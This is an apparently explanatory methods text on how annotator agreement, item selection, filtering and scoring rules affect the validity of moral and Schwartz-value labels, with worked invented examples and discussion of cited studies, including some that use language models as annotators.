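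Lo and colleagues sorted annotators into two clusters by their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. The 16 people in the smaller cluster gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity than the 41 in the larger one. Both clusters rated the comments' unacceptability at 2.03 on average, but they differed on particular celebrities. The smaller cluster was harsher on comments about the presenter Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and more lenient on comments about the influencer Andrew Tate (1.66 against 1.78). Annotators saw different samples of comments about each celebrity, which may explain some of these differences.

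The smaller cluster included 11 of the 30 students but only 2 of the 17 activists, though with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. Still, if Lo and colleagues had recruited only those activists, the smaller cluster's outlook would have been almost absent, and nobody could have detected this from alpha. Balancing the pool by age and gender wouldn't have guaranteed a mix of moral outlooks either, since neither was significantly related to annotators' scores on the foundations.

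*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports that the 23 trained annotators of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus agreed less on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness, as measured by alpha. It cites earlier research in which people across the political spectrum endorsed care and fairness, while fewer endorsed the other three. Annotators may therefore agree more about care partly because nearly all of them share that concern, and sharing it doesn't make their labels more accurate. The difference may also partly reflect how often each label was used, because chance-corrected coefficients tend to be lower for rare labels, and annotators marked purity in only 9% of their annotations, compared with 20% for care.

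Much of the disagreement in the corpus was systematic. Ren and colleagues trained a language model to predict individual annotators' labels, first from the tweet alone and then from the tweet and the annotator's identity. Adding the identity raised the average F1 score, an accuracy measure that here weights rare and common labels equally, from 62.6 to 72.8. The gain was largest for purity (16.6 points) and authority (14.0), and smallest for fairness (5.2). The annotators evidently had stable habits, but Ren and colleagues had no data on their backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether these habits came from moral outlook or, for example, from a general readiness to apply a label.

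### Agreement within and between pools

A team can look for a pool's shared assumptions by having a second pool label the same texts with the same codebook. If both pools read the texts alike, annotators should agree with members of the other pool about as often as with members of their own. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, proposed a coefficient for this comparison, based on Cohen's kappa:

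κₓ = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

The team calculates dₒ by pairing every annotator in one pool with every annotator in the other and counting how often they label the same text differently. It calculates dₑ, the disagreement expected by chance, in the same way but also pairs labels from different texts. The scale is the same as kappa's.

The table shows how many of ten texts each annotator marks as "loyalty" in an invented example with two annotators in each pool.

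| Texts | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four in which an adult child obeys a parent | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three in which someone stands by a friend | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three about the weather | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

A1 and A2 agree on nine of the ten texts, as do B1 and B2, and kappa is about 0.78 for each pair. Many teams would be satisfied with either pool.

Pairing each annotator in one pool with each annotator in the other gives four pairs and 40 comparisons. A1 differs from B1 on four texts and from B2 on five, while A2 differs from B1 on five and from B2 on six. That makes 20 disagreements, so dₒ is 0.50. The first pool marks 65% of texts on average and the second 35%, so dₑ is 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545. The coefficient is therefore 1 − 0.50 / 0.545, or about 0.08.

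Without the four texts about parents, kappa is 0.67 within each pool and κₓ between the pools is 0.68. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) notes that agreement within and between pools is equal in a perfect replication. The pools evidently share an idea of loyalty to friends but not of loyalty to parents, so the team knows to reread the four texts about parents.

Wong and colleagues applied this approach to 4 million judgements of facial expressions. Suppose raters in each of two cities share an idea of what contentment looks like, but the idea differs between the cities. Agreement would then be high within each city and low between them.

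Careless annotators can also lower κₓ, so Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing κₓ by the square roots of the two within-pool coefficients. In the invented example, this gives 0.08 / (√0.78 × √0.78), or about 0.1, so carelessness explains almost none of the gap. The group association index in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) instead divides agreement within a pool by agreement between pools. It is above 1 when members of a pool agree more with one another than with outsiders, but it becomes unstable when agreement between pools is close to zero. *GRASP* (2023) also compares the most common label in each pool, which shows whether the pools would produce different datasets after a vote.

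The second pool could also consist of experts. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a blog post, treats κₓ as a measure of validity in that case. In its example, two groups of non-experts checked advertisements against a policy, one using old software and the other using new software. The group using the old software was more consistent than the experts. The group using the new software was less consistent, but its labels were closer to the experts' labels. For a value label, this comparison is limited by how well the experts understand the theory.

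### The pool as a source of variance

Generalizability theory extends the comparison to any number of pools. Lee Cronbach, who wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity with Meehl, developed it with other psychologists in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, the reliability of a set of scores depends on what the results should generalise to, such as other annotators from the same pool or annotators from other pools. A team has to specify this first, and then estimates how much each source of difference contributes to the variance in scores.

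Suppose annotators from several pools score texts for loyalty. Differences between texts that all pools recognise contribute a variance of 0.4, differences in how each pool reads particular texts contribute 0.3, and individual annotators contribute another 0.3. We can ignore any constant tendency to give high or low scores, because it doesn't change the order of the texts. Two annotators from the same pool share the first two parts, so their scores correlate at 0.7, while annotators from different pools share only the first, so their scores correlate at 0.4.

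If the team averages the scores of n annotators from each of m pools, the coefficient for generalising to other pools is:

G = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3/m + 0.3/(m × n))

The table compares this with the reliability the team would find if it hired new annotators from the same pools.

| Annotators for each text | Reliability with new annotators from the same pools | G, for generalising to other pools |
|---|---|---|
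| 10 from one pool | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 from one pool | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 2 from each of five pools | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 1 from each of ten pools | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Adding 990 annotators from the same pool barely changes G, but spreading the original ten across five pools raises it from 0.55 to 0.82. Spreading them also slightly lowers the usual reliability figure, so a team that looked only at that figure would choose the worse design.

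To estimate these variances, a team needs several annotators from each pool to label the same texts. With one annotator per pool, the team can't tell whether a reading is shared by the pool or particular to that annotator. With only two pools, its estimate of how much pools differ will be very rough.

### Agreement and disagreement between pools

A pool whose members think alike can still produce unbiased labels, though it may hide a bias. In the invented example, the texts about parents may really present obedience as loyalty, in which case the first pool is right. The low κₓ shows that the pools differ, but someone has to compare the texts with the definition to decide which pool applied it correctly.

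Close agreement among diverse annotators doesn't establish validity either, because they may all share a misreading. Annotators from ten countries who all use the everyday English meaning of "benevolence" would probably agree that a donation to distant strangers is benevolent, contrary to Schwartz's definition. In the variance calculation, their mistake would be part of the 0.4 common to all pools, so it would count towards G.

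Pools that look diverse may also have much in common. Davani and colleagues' participants lived in 21 countries, but all of them reported a high level of English and joined through the same recruitment platform. Adding a pool can expose only assumptions that its members don't share with the other pools. Agreement between pools is still better evidence than agreement within one, because it rules out more of the errors annotators could share.

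### When a narrow pool is appropriate

A team may want to know how one community reads a text. If a church wants to know whether its members find loyalty in its newsletter, the construct is what members perceive, as in the earlier example of a company's customers, so adding annotators from ten other countries would make the labels worse. Members may also recognise allusions that outsiders miss. Lo and colleagues chose people with an interest in canceling over ordinary crowd workers for a related reason.

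The annotators still have to represent the community. Thirty-eight of Lo and colleagues' 57 annotators were Italian, and the team acknowledges that most had experienced canceling as spectators, so their labels are weak evidence of how targets of canceling would read the comments. Members of a community may also disagree. If older and younger members of the church read the newsletter differently, researchers should report both readings instead of averaging them.

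Problems also arise when people apply one community's labels to another. Davani and colleagues compared their participants' offensiveness ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that rates comments for toxicity. The tool's scores correlated most strongly with ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those from Oceania and the region that includes China. Davani and colleagues are concerned that the scores correlate poorly with North American ratings, because they assume North American websites are the main users of the English version. Toxicity and offensiveness are different constructs, which probably lowers all the correlations. A website could check how well the tool suits its readers by asking a sample of them to rate some of the site's comments for toxicity.

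## How item selection and scoring rules raise agreement

Agreement also depends on which texts the annotators receive. The same people with the same codebook will agree more often if most of the texts are easy.

Suppose two annotators decide whether each text expresses benevolence. Each answers "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50. They agree on 98% of the easy texts and 60% of the hard ones. If half the texts are easy, the annotators agree on 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 79% overall, and kappa is (0.79 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.58. If nine in ten texts are easy, the annotators agree on 94.2%, and kappa is 0.88.

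| Share of easy texts | Overall agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.20 |
| Half | 79% | 0.58 |
| Three quarters | 88.5% | 0.77 |
| Nine in ten | 94.2% | 0.88 |
| All | 98% | 0.96 |

If about 79% of the texts were easy, the team would reach the strict kappa cutoff of 0.80, even though kappa on the hard texts alone would still be 0.20.

### What hard texts can show

Hard texts tend to be the ones that test validity. Suppose a team wants to know whether its annotators follow Schwartz's definition of benevolence or count any act of kindness. Both rules give "yes" for a text about a woman nursing her husband and "no" for a weather report. The annotators could label thousands of such texts correctly, and the team would still not know which rule they were following.

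A donation to strangers is more informative about which rule annotators follow, because only the broad rule counts it as benevolence. Suppose annotators who follow Schwartz's rule answer "no" to such texts 80% of the time, and those who follow the broad rule do so 20% of the time. Each "no" then multiplies the odds in favor of Schwartz's rule by four, and three independent "no" answers multiply them by 64. A "yes" for the woman nursing her husband does not change the odds.

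The team needs texts for which rival readings of the codebook predict different labels. Difficulty alone doesn't identify them, because a garbled sentence is hard to label under any rule, and annotators who all follow the broad rule will find the donation easy and agree about it. The informative texts mostly lie on the border between neighbouring values. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, the study of 1,000 Russian texts, reports that 50.9% of the language models' errors were labels next to the right one on Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4% if the wrong labels were shuffled at random.

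### How easy texts come to dominate

A team that collects texts by searching for "kindness" or "volunteer" will mostly find texts that name the value outright, and will miss those that show it without naming it, such as a man's account of lending his brother the rent. Choosing the texts that a model labels most confidently has much the same effect, since people and models often find the same texts clear. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) reports an alpha of only 0.305 among annotators who labelled 1,000 arguments by political position. Agreement was higher on arguments classed as confident and fell sharply when ambiguous ones were included.

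Keeping only the items that annotators feel confident about can also raise agreement. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, three people judged each of 150 pairs and recorded whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain, about twice the 0.270 on the other 109.

Including texts that plainly express no value also raises agreement. In the invented table from the first section, two annotators agreed on 85 of 100 sentences, with a kappa of 0.68. Adding 900 weather reports that both annotators mark "other" raises their agreement to 98.5%, without any change to their labels on the original sentences. Chance agreement rises too, to about 93%, but kappa still increases to 0.79.

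Rare labels can also lower kappa, which makes it hard to compare between values. Suppose each annotator labels 95% of texts correctly, whether or not the value is present, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 90.5% of texts however common benevolence is. Kappa is 0.81 if half the texts express benevolence, but 0.45 if only 5% do, because chance agreement rises from 50% to 83%. The weather reports raised kappa only because no annotator mislabeled any of them.

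A team can avoid part of this problem by measuring how often one annotator labels a sentence "benevolence" when the other does. In the invented table, the two annotators used the label 75 times in total, and 60 of those uses were on sentences they both labeled "benevolence". The rate is therefore 80%, whether or not the weather reports are included.

### Discarding texts without consensus

Some teams remove the texts on which labellers disagree. In *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of factual claims generated by language models, two models checked every claim, and the team kept a text only if the models agreed on all of its claims. This filter raised kappa between human annotators from 0.797 to 0.922. It also shifted the benchmark toward texts with fewer claims. The removed texts contained 5.30 claims on average, compared with 4.26 in those that remained, since a text with more claims gives the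 two models more chances to disagree.

Discarding texts on which annotators disagree works well if their mistakes are independent, but it does little to correct mistakes they share. The two annotators from an earlier section both go by warmth of tone and occasionally misjudge it. Discarding the 18% of texts on which they disagree leaves labels that match perfectly, but only 65% of them are right, compared with 62% before. The filter removes texts where only one annotator misjudged the tone, but it doesn't remove the errors that come from relying on tone in the first place.

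But a consensus filter doesn't always leave only trivial texts. In *PADMÉ*, filtering the pairs with automated judges raised agreement between the human annotators without favouring the pairs they felt sure about. Their average confidence afterwards was 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2.

### What pooled and average figures hide

Many value codebooks ask a separate yes-or-no question about each value, and a team may calculate one kappa for all the answers together. That kappa can be high even if annotators can't recognise any of the values. Suppose two annotators on a family forum mark "benevolence" on a random 90% of posts and "power" on a random 10%, without reading them. They agree on 82% of posts for each value, as expected by chance, so both kappas are 0. Half of the pooled answers are "yes", so chance agreement is 50% and the pooled kappa is 0.64. This reflects only the annotators' shared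 assumption that benevolence is more common than power on the forum.

An average of separate coefficients avoids that error but can still hide a label that doesn't work. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) trained a classifier to detect moral foundations in images and had three annotators check each of 200 images. The table gives the agreement among annotators, the share of images on which they reached consensus, and the classifier's agreement with their majority label.

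| Foundation | Annotators' alpha | Images with consensus | Classifier's kappa with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.417 | 85.1% | 0.451 |
| Purity | 0.397 | 93.8% | 0.216 |
| Loyalty | 0.293 | 88.4% | 0.338 |
| Authority | 0.217 | 83.7% | 0.024 |
| Fairness | 0.184 | 94.6% | 0.233 |

The average alpha is 0.30, and the classifier's average kappa is 0.25. A reader can't tell from either average that the classifier's authority labels match the majority barely more often than expected by chance. Condez and colleagues conclude that the classifier captures genuine moral patterns, which is reasonable for care but not for authority.

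They explain the order of the alphas partly by the greater cultural variation in views of fairness and authority. Fairness has the lowest alpha but the most consensus, so another possible explanation for its low alpha is that annotators saw fairness in very few images. Its alpha is also a rough estimate, with a reported margin of 0.145 either way.

Agreement on Schwartz's values is just as uneven. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) used four crowd workers' original labels for a collection of arguments. On the conventional verbal scale for kappa, agreement was "substantial" for benevolence–dependability, "moderate" for benevolence–caring and only "fair" for universalism–concern. An average across values would be of little use to someone studying universalism.

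### The Russian study of Schwartz's values

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* illustrates several of these effects. The researchers began with 70,649 Russian texts, which they labelled using ValueLlama, a model specialised in detecting values. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 43,165 of them separately, with the option of answering "none". The two models chose the same value for 14,516 texts, about a third. From this group, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each of the ten values, limiting how many could come from one source. The final 1,000 are about 2% of the texts that both models had labelled.

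The filter removed a larger share of texts for some values than for others. The models agreed on 58% of the texts that ValueLlama had labelled "power" but only 28% of those it had labelled "benevolence". GPT-4.1-mini found no value in 18% of the benevolence texts and chose a different value for the remaining 54%. Some of these disagreements must be mistakes by ValueLlama. Others probably involve texts in which benevolence is hard to separate from a neighbouring value, and those texts would have been the best test of the label.

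The label on which both models agreed became the reference label. Two human annotators then labelled each text without seeing it.

| Result | Figure | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two annotators chose the reference label | 95.0% | The reference label is seldom one that no informed reader would choose |
| Both annotators chose it | 61.1% | On these texts, two people and two models reached the same label separately |
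| A single annotator's label matched it | 78.1% (kappa 0.756) | The reference label predicts one annotator's choice fairly well |
| The two annotators matched each other | 62.4% (kappa 0.582) | Human labelling is moderately repeatable on texts chosen for clarity |

The 95.0% figure, the share of texts on which at least one of two annotators chose the reference label, is the most flattering and the easiest to misread. If each annotator independently had a 78.1% chance of choosing that label, at least one would choose it on 95.2% of texts, and both would on 61.0%. The observed figures are almost identical to these, so the 95.0% is largely a result of the scoring rule and adds little to the 78.1%.

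The close fit also suggests that the texts were about equally difficult. If the set had mixed very easy texts with very hard ones, the two annotators would have tended to choose the reference label on the same texts, and both would have chosen it on more than 61.0% of the texts. The selection may have removed the hardest texts, which would help explain why the rest were similar in difficulty.

Other parts of the result favour the reference labels. The two annotators chose the same label for 624 texts, and for 611 of these it was the reference label. They worked from definitions, so their agreement with the reference labels is better evidence than a third model's would have been. But this evidence covers only the selected texts, so the kappa of 0.582 does not estimate how well people would agree on the original 70,649. Agreement there would probably be lower.

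The research team acknowledges that its method favours clear examples and that ambiguity may be more common in natural text. It also repeated its main analysis on the 950 texts with support from at least one annotator and on the 611 with support from both. The tested models averaged 68.3% accuracy on the full set, 69.1% on the 950 and 70.6% on the 611, and all eight recurring confusions between values remained. Doubtful reference labels therefore don't explain those confusions. But every text had already passed the two-model filter, so the comparison can't show what that filter changed.

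### Asking whether a label is reasonable

The question that annotators answer also affects agreement. In the Russian study, they chose one of ten values without seeing a suggested answer. A team can instead show annotators a label and ask whether it is reasonable.

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model assigned each post one of Schwartz's values and predicted the verdict that someone who cared strongly about that value would give. Two annotators rated 290 of these items from 1 to 5, giving the value labels an average of 4.10 and the predicted verdicts an average of 4.38. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between ratings more than small ones, was 0.711 for the values and 0.695 for the verdicts. The annotators were within one point of each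 other more than 90% of the time.

In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses a friend a large loan. The model labels the post "security", but "benevolence" would also be reasonable, since the friend needed help. Suppose three of the ten values are defensible for every post. Two annotators who each pick one of the three at random will match a third of the time, with a kappa of about 0.26 if all ten values are equally common. If they were instead shown any one of the three as the label, both would accept it. Seeing a label may also lead them to look for evidence of it that they would otherwise have overlooked.

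High ratings therefore support the claim that a label is defensible, but not that it is the best one or that another annotator would choose it. Nie and colleagues make only the weaker claim. They note that the posts often allow several interpretations, and they treat the labels as a proxy, not ground truth. The weighted kappa is also informative, because two people who gave fours and fives at random would always be within one point of each other but would have a kappa near 0. We can't measure the effect of the format by comparing 0.711 with the Russian study's 0.582, because the texts, annotators and coefficients all differ.

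A team could measure how much showing annotators a label raises agreement by randomly assigning them either to label the same texts blind or to rate displayed labels. It could also display a randomly chosen value on some texts. If these random labels received an average rating of 3.8, an average of 4.10 for the actual labels would be much weaker evidence that those labels fit the texts.

### Familiar texts and lenient scoring

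Language models that serve as annotators may agree because they have seen the texts before, which is seldom true of people. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested for this in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* by having five models rate moral dilemmas on six moral foundations, from −2 to 2. Of the dilemmas, 847 came from a Reddit forum and 1,048 were adapted from a Chinese benchmark. If the models agreed mainly because they remembered the Reddit posts, they should have agreed less on the Chinese dilemmas. Agreement (alpha) was 0.632 for the Reddit posts and 0.636 for the Chinese dilemmas.

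The result is evidence against a large effect of familiarity with Reddit, but it can't rule out a smaller one because the datasets differ in other ways. The Reddit posts are mostly about families, while the Chinese dilemmas are mostly about institutions and may be easier to rate. The models could also have seen the Chinese benchmark during training. New dilemmas on matched subjects, written after the models were trained, would make a better comparison.

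The same ratings show different levels of agreement under different scoring rules. On the Reddit posts, 95% of ratings were within one point of the five models' median and 74% were equal to it, while alpha was 0.63. On a scale from −2 to 2, a model that always answered 0 would be within one point of every median except the two extremes. Alpha ranged from 0.44 for purity to 0.72 for care, with an average of 0.55 over the six foundations. Pooling across foundations could explain why alpha was higher than this average for both datasets.

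Two members of the team then rated 40 cases, made up of 20 stories in two languages, without seeing the models' scores. The team chose the stories to include many that had divided the models. For proportionality, the average human rating was within one point of the models' median on 83% of cases, but weighted kappa was 0.00. For care, 78% were within one point and kappa was 0.41. Agreement was therefore slightly higher for proportionality under the within-one-point rule, but much higher for care under kappa. With 20 stories the figures are imprecise, and the team describes them as a worst case. A random sample would probably have shown higher agreement but revealed less about the difficult dilemmas.

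### Reporting agreement by difficulty

The simplest remedy is to report agreement separately for easy and hard texts. The team has to decide which texts are hard before it looks at the labels, because if "hard" means that annotators disagreed, low agreement on hard texts is guaranteed. For benevolence, it could set aside texts about helping strangers or distant acquaintances, where the theory predicts difficulty. A model can help find other hard texts. Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to predict which arguments would divide annotators, and the best had an average F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing.

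Separate figures for easy and hard texts also let readers estimate agreement on their own material. If only 30% of a reader's texts are easy, the reader can expect the annotators from the start of this section to agree on 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 60% = 71.4% of the texts. If both labels are still equally common, kappa will be about 0.43.

Teams should publish the texts they discard, with the original labels and the reason for each removal. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions in Urdu, comes close. Its team kept 14,459 of 17,565 questions and reports how many it excluded for each reason, including 1,611 on which annotators chose different answers. The team calculated agreement before dropping those 1,611 and got 90%. Agreement calculated afterwards would have been 100%, because only questions with matching answers would have remained. Even the 90% leaves out questions that annotators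 had flagged or felt unsure about.

Researchers who filter items should report their main results with and without the filter. Murthy, Karimi Monsefi and Ramnath (2026) do this in *KathaTrace* for a benchmark that tests whether a story's meaning survives when software turns it into pictures. They remove questions that can't be answered even with both the text and the pictures. Filtering barely changed the ranking of the systems they tested (correlation of 0.96). But the ambiguity rate was 3% for stories driven by action and 22% for symbolic ones, so the filtered benchmark under-represents the stories whose meaning is hardest to read. The moral labels also had the lowest pass rate when human reviewers checked the dataset.

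Readers need to know which items each figure covers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of word-meaning labels, reports agreement among its experts on all 363 items they reviewed. It separately compares models with people on the 307 hard items that remained after adjudication.

Filtering out disputed items is sound when a team wants clear anchor cases, such as examples for a codebook, a test for new annotators, or a check on whether a model recognises a value when it is obvious. Exam questions should have one right answer, so removing disputed ones makes sense. The Russian texts also suit their purpose, since a model that confuses universalism with benevolence in clear examples is unlikely to do better on unclear ones. But success on anchor cases doesn't show that a model or an annotator can classify texts that fall between two values. The team also has to check the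 anchors against the theory, since a consensus filter keeps any text that every labeller got wrong in the same way.

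## Do the labels relate to one another as the theory predicts?

Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values predicts how value labels vary together. Scores for benevolence should rise with scores for its neighbour, universalism, and fall as scores for achievement and power rise. Labels have structural validity to the extent that they show these relations.

Agreement between annotators doesn't test whether the labels relate to one another as the theory predicts. Two annotators who both gave long texts high scores for benevolence and power, and short texts low scores for both, would agree perfectly, but the two values would rise together when the theory says they should diverge.

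### From scores to correlations

To test the prediction, a team needs either separate ratings of all the values on each text or totals for each value over many texts by the same author. If annotators choose only one value per text, choosing one excludes the others, so the labels have to correlate negatively. With ten equally common labels, every pair correlates at −0.11 whatever the labels mean.

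The labels also have to distinguish a text that doesn't mention a value from one that rejects it. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rates people's chat messages for Schwartz's ten values from 1 to 5, where a 1 is supposed to mean that the writer rejects the value. In early trials, 38% of the ratings were 1, but in about 70% of those cases a stronger model found no evidence either way. Clearer instructions cut the number of 1s by about half. Without that change, any two values that rarely came up would often both have received a 1, which would have made them seem related.

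The next step is to centre the scores by subtracting each author's average over all ten values, because some authors write more, or more emphatically, and get higher scores for everything. In the invented example below, this overall level varies as much across authors as the centred scores do, so each raw correlation is halfway between the centred correlation and 1.

| Pair | Steps apart on the circle | Raw correlation | Centred correlation |
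|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and universalism | 1 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Achievement and power | 1 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Universalism and achievement | 4 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Benevolence and power | 4 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Benevolence and achievement | 5 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| Universalism and power | 5 | 0.28 | −0.44 |

Before centring, benevolence and power seem to go together. But centring creates some negative correlation of its own, because each author's centred scores must sum to zero. Ten unrelated values with equal variances would correlate at −0.11 after centring. A slightly negative correlation is therefore not evidence that two values conflict, and the team should check whether correlations fall as the distance between values in the theory increases.

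Here the labels do relate to one another as the theory predicts. The rank correlation between steps and centred correlations is −0.96, the lowest possible given the tied distances. But this isn't much evidence, because with only four values, one in six ways of arranging them among their positions would fit as well. Ten values can go round a circle in 181,440 orders, so a team that scores all ten can compare the theoretical order with several thousand random ones and count how many fit at least as well.

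### From correlations to a map

Researchers usually also draw the result, using multidimensional scaling. This technique places each value as a point on a plane, so that strongly correlated values are close together and negatively correlated ones are far apart. The software moves the points until the distances on the map fit the correlations as well as possible. Stress-1 measures the remaining misfit:

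Stress-1 = √(Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd²)

Here d is the distance between two points on the map, and d̂ is the distance implied by the correlations. A stress of 0 is a perfect fit. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* reports 0.056 for survey data from Switzerland and the UK, with the values in the expected circle. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports 0.246, which it calls relatively poor, for a map that also included six values from another questionnaire. It still concludes that the map generally replicates Schwartz's structure, after drawing borders between the values and allowing each border to bend once. Drawing the borders afterwards makes it possible to find a circle in a rather loose scatter of points.

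A map of this kind has no natural orientation, so the software rotates, flips and resizes it to match the theoretical circle as closely as possible. This is called Procrustes rotation. A common measure of the match is Tucker's phi:

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

For one dimension of the map, x is a value's coordinate on the observed map and y is its coordinate on the theoretical one. Researchers often treat a phi above 0.85 as a successful replication.

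*What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl, 2023) shows why a fixed cutoff can mislead. The study asked a now long outdated model to elaborate on questionnaire items, definitions and names of values, then counted value-related words in its answers. The overall phi was between 0.918 and 0.933, but on the second dimension it was only 0.41 to 0.53, and universalism landed near security and conformity.

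The overall figures are higher than those for either dimension, which is impossible if phi is calculated from the coordinates. They were probably calculated from the distances between points instead. Distances are never negative, so phi is fairly high between any two circles. If we place ten values evenly round a circle and shuffle their order at random, the distances before and after have an average phi of 0.89. A random order would usually pass the 0.85 cutoff, so comparing the figures with those for random orders is more informative than applying the cutoff.

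### Values in private chats

In the main study of *Value Faces*, 18 participants contributed 79 chat logs, which the system divided into 5,869 conversations. The language model rated each participant's side of every conversation for the ten values. The third column of the table shows the average correlations after centring each participant's ratings. The numbers in the last column are invented for comparison.

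| Steps apart | Pairs of values | *Value Faces* | Labels that follow two cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 10 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.17 | −0.30 |

The correlations fall at every step, as the theory predicts, but they are weak. Ratings for opposing values share less than 3% of their variance. Across the 45 pairs of values, their rank correlation with distance is about −0.55. Koo and colleagues report p < 0.001 for this result, but the pairs aren't independent, since each value belongs to nine of them. A test that shuffles the values would be better, though such a steady decline would probably still be significant. The results for tradition and universalism are less certain, because the model found evidence about them in only about a fifth of the conversations.

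The last column shows the correlations we would expect from a labeller that ignored values and responded only to two unrelated features of style, such as warmth and liveliness. Suppose it scores a value at angle θ on the circle as cos θ × warmth + sin θ × liveliness. The correlation between two labels is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.81 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. If random error makes up 70% of each score's variance, these correlations shrink to the ones in the table. No real labeller would weight its cues so neatly, but one that took warm words for benevolence, forceful ones for power, lively ones for stimulation and cautious ones for security would produce similar correlations.

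One participant's account suggests that style affected the ratings. In one of his close friendships, teasing and bluntness were signs of familiarity. His benevolence score for that friendship had risen over time, which he associated with growing formality, and he said the friendship would be better if the two were "less benevolent towards each other". The model seems to have scored politeness as concern for a friend's welfare.

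Koo and colleagues also compared the ratings with what participants said about themselves. Before seeing any results, participants rated their agreement with up to ten statements of the form "I show more [value] toward [one contact or group] than [another]". With neutral answers excluded, 71.2% of the 174 responses matched the direction of the system's ratings, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. For each additional standard deviation of difference in the ratings, the odds of stronger agreement rose by a factor of 1.78.

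This is stronger evidence than the circle, because the answers came from people who knew the relationships and hadn't seen the ratings. But the 71.2% applies only to larger differences and probably overstates how well the system detects ordinary ones, since the team chose the statements from the largest differences it had found for each participant. The team reasoned, fairly, that people can't judge very small differences in their own behaviour.

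The participants and the system could also have responded to the subject of a chat. One man scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, and he attributed the score to what the group talked about. The team didn't have human annotators check the labels, because this would have exposed private messages and outsiders would have lacked the context. Participants found mistakes when they looked at individual conversations. The model had given one of them a low universalism rating because it treated a joke to his mother as literal. Errors like this can leave the average correlations almost unchanged.

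### Adding the circle afterwards

A team can also make labels fit the circle without reading the texts any better. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a language model to detect Schwartz's nineteen values in about 74,000 annotated sentences. They then added a program that revises the model's labels for each sentence. It keeps labels for which the model has strong evidence, favours combinations of neighbouring values, and penalises combinations of opposing ones.

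For comparison, they ran the same program with the values in a random order, and with distances based on how often the labels occurred together in the training data. Their "geometry cost" combines three measures of how errors are distributed around Schwartz's circle. A lower score means the labels fit the circle better.

| Revision of the labels | Accuracy (average F1) | Geometry cost |
|---|---|---|
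| None | 0.2934 | 0.5634 |
| Random order | 0.2935 | 0.5625 |
| Co-occurrence in the training data | 0.2935 | 0.5628 |
| Schwartz's circle | 0.2943 | 0.5480 |

Only Schwartz's order lowered the penalty noticeably, and its advantage over the random order was significant in all five training runs. The controls rule out the possibility that any tidy arrangement would have done the same. But Schwartz's circle also defines the penalty that Yeste and Rosso tuned the program to reduce, so a program built on a different order was always likely to do worse.

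Accuracy, the more independent check, hardly changed. The tuning rule allowed only settings that kept accuracy close to its original level, and Yeste and Rosso claim an improvement in coherence, not accuracy. In a separate experiment, they built the circle into the model's training, and a random order reduced errors on the far side of the circle at least as much as the true order did.

The program changed only about 2.5% of the sentences. Someone who didn't know that the program had created part of the structure could easily take the revised labels' unusually good fit to the circle as evidence that the model understood values.

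### People's priorities and the contents of texts

Even if nobody has adjusted the labels, texts may not follow the circle, because researchers established it by asking people about their own values. According to Epstein and colleagues, the original ten values came from a questionnaire given to 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch later gave a revised questionnaire to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and multidimensional scaling reproduced the theoretical order of all nineteen values. These results mean that people who care more than others about achievement tend to care less about benevolence.

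A text can easily contain two opposing values. "I turned down the promotion so that I could look after my mother" describes a conflict between them, which is the reason for writing it. In a collection of such dilemmas, accurate labels for opposing values might often occur together, especially if a label records only that a value is at stake. Yeste and Rosso's data originally distinguished sentences in which a value is attained from those in which it is constrained, but they merged the two categories because they were studying only whether values were present.

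Short texts create the opposite problem. Benevolence and universalism are compatible, but a sentence about helping a sick friend (benevolence) seldom also mentions protecting the rainforest (universalism). In Yeste and Rosso's data, sentences labelled with at least one value averaged only 1.13 values, so there was little co-occurrence to analyse.

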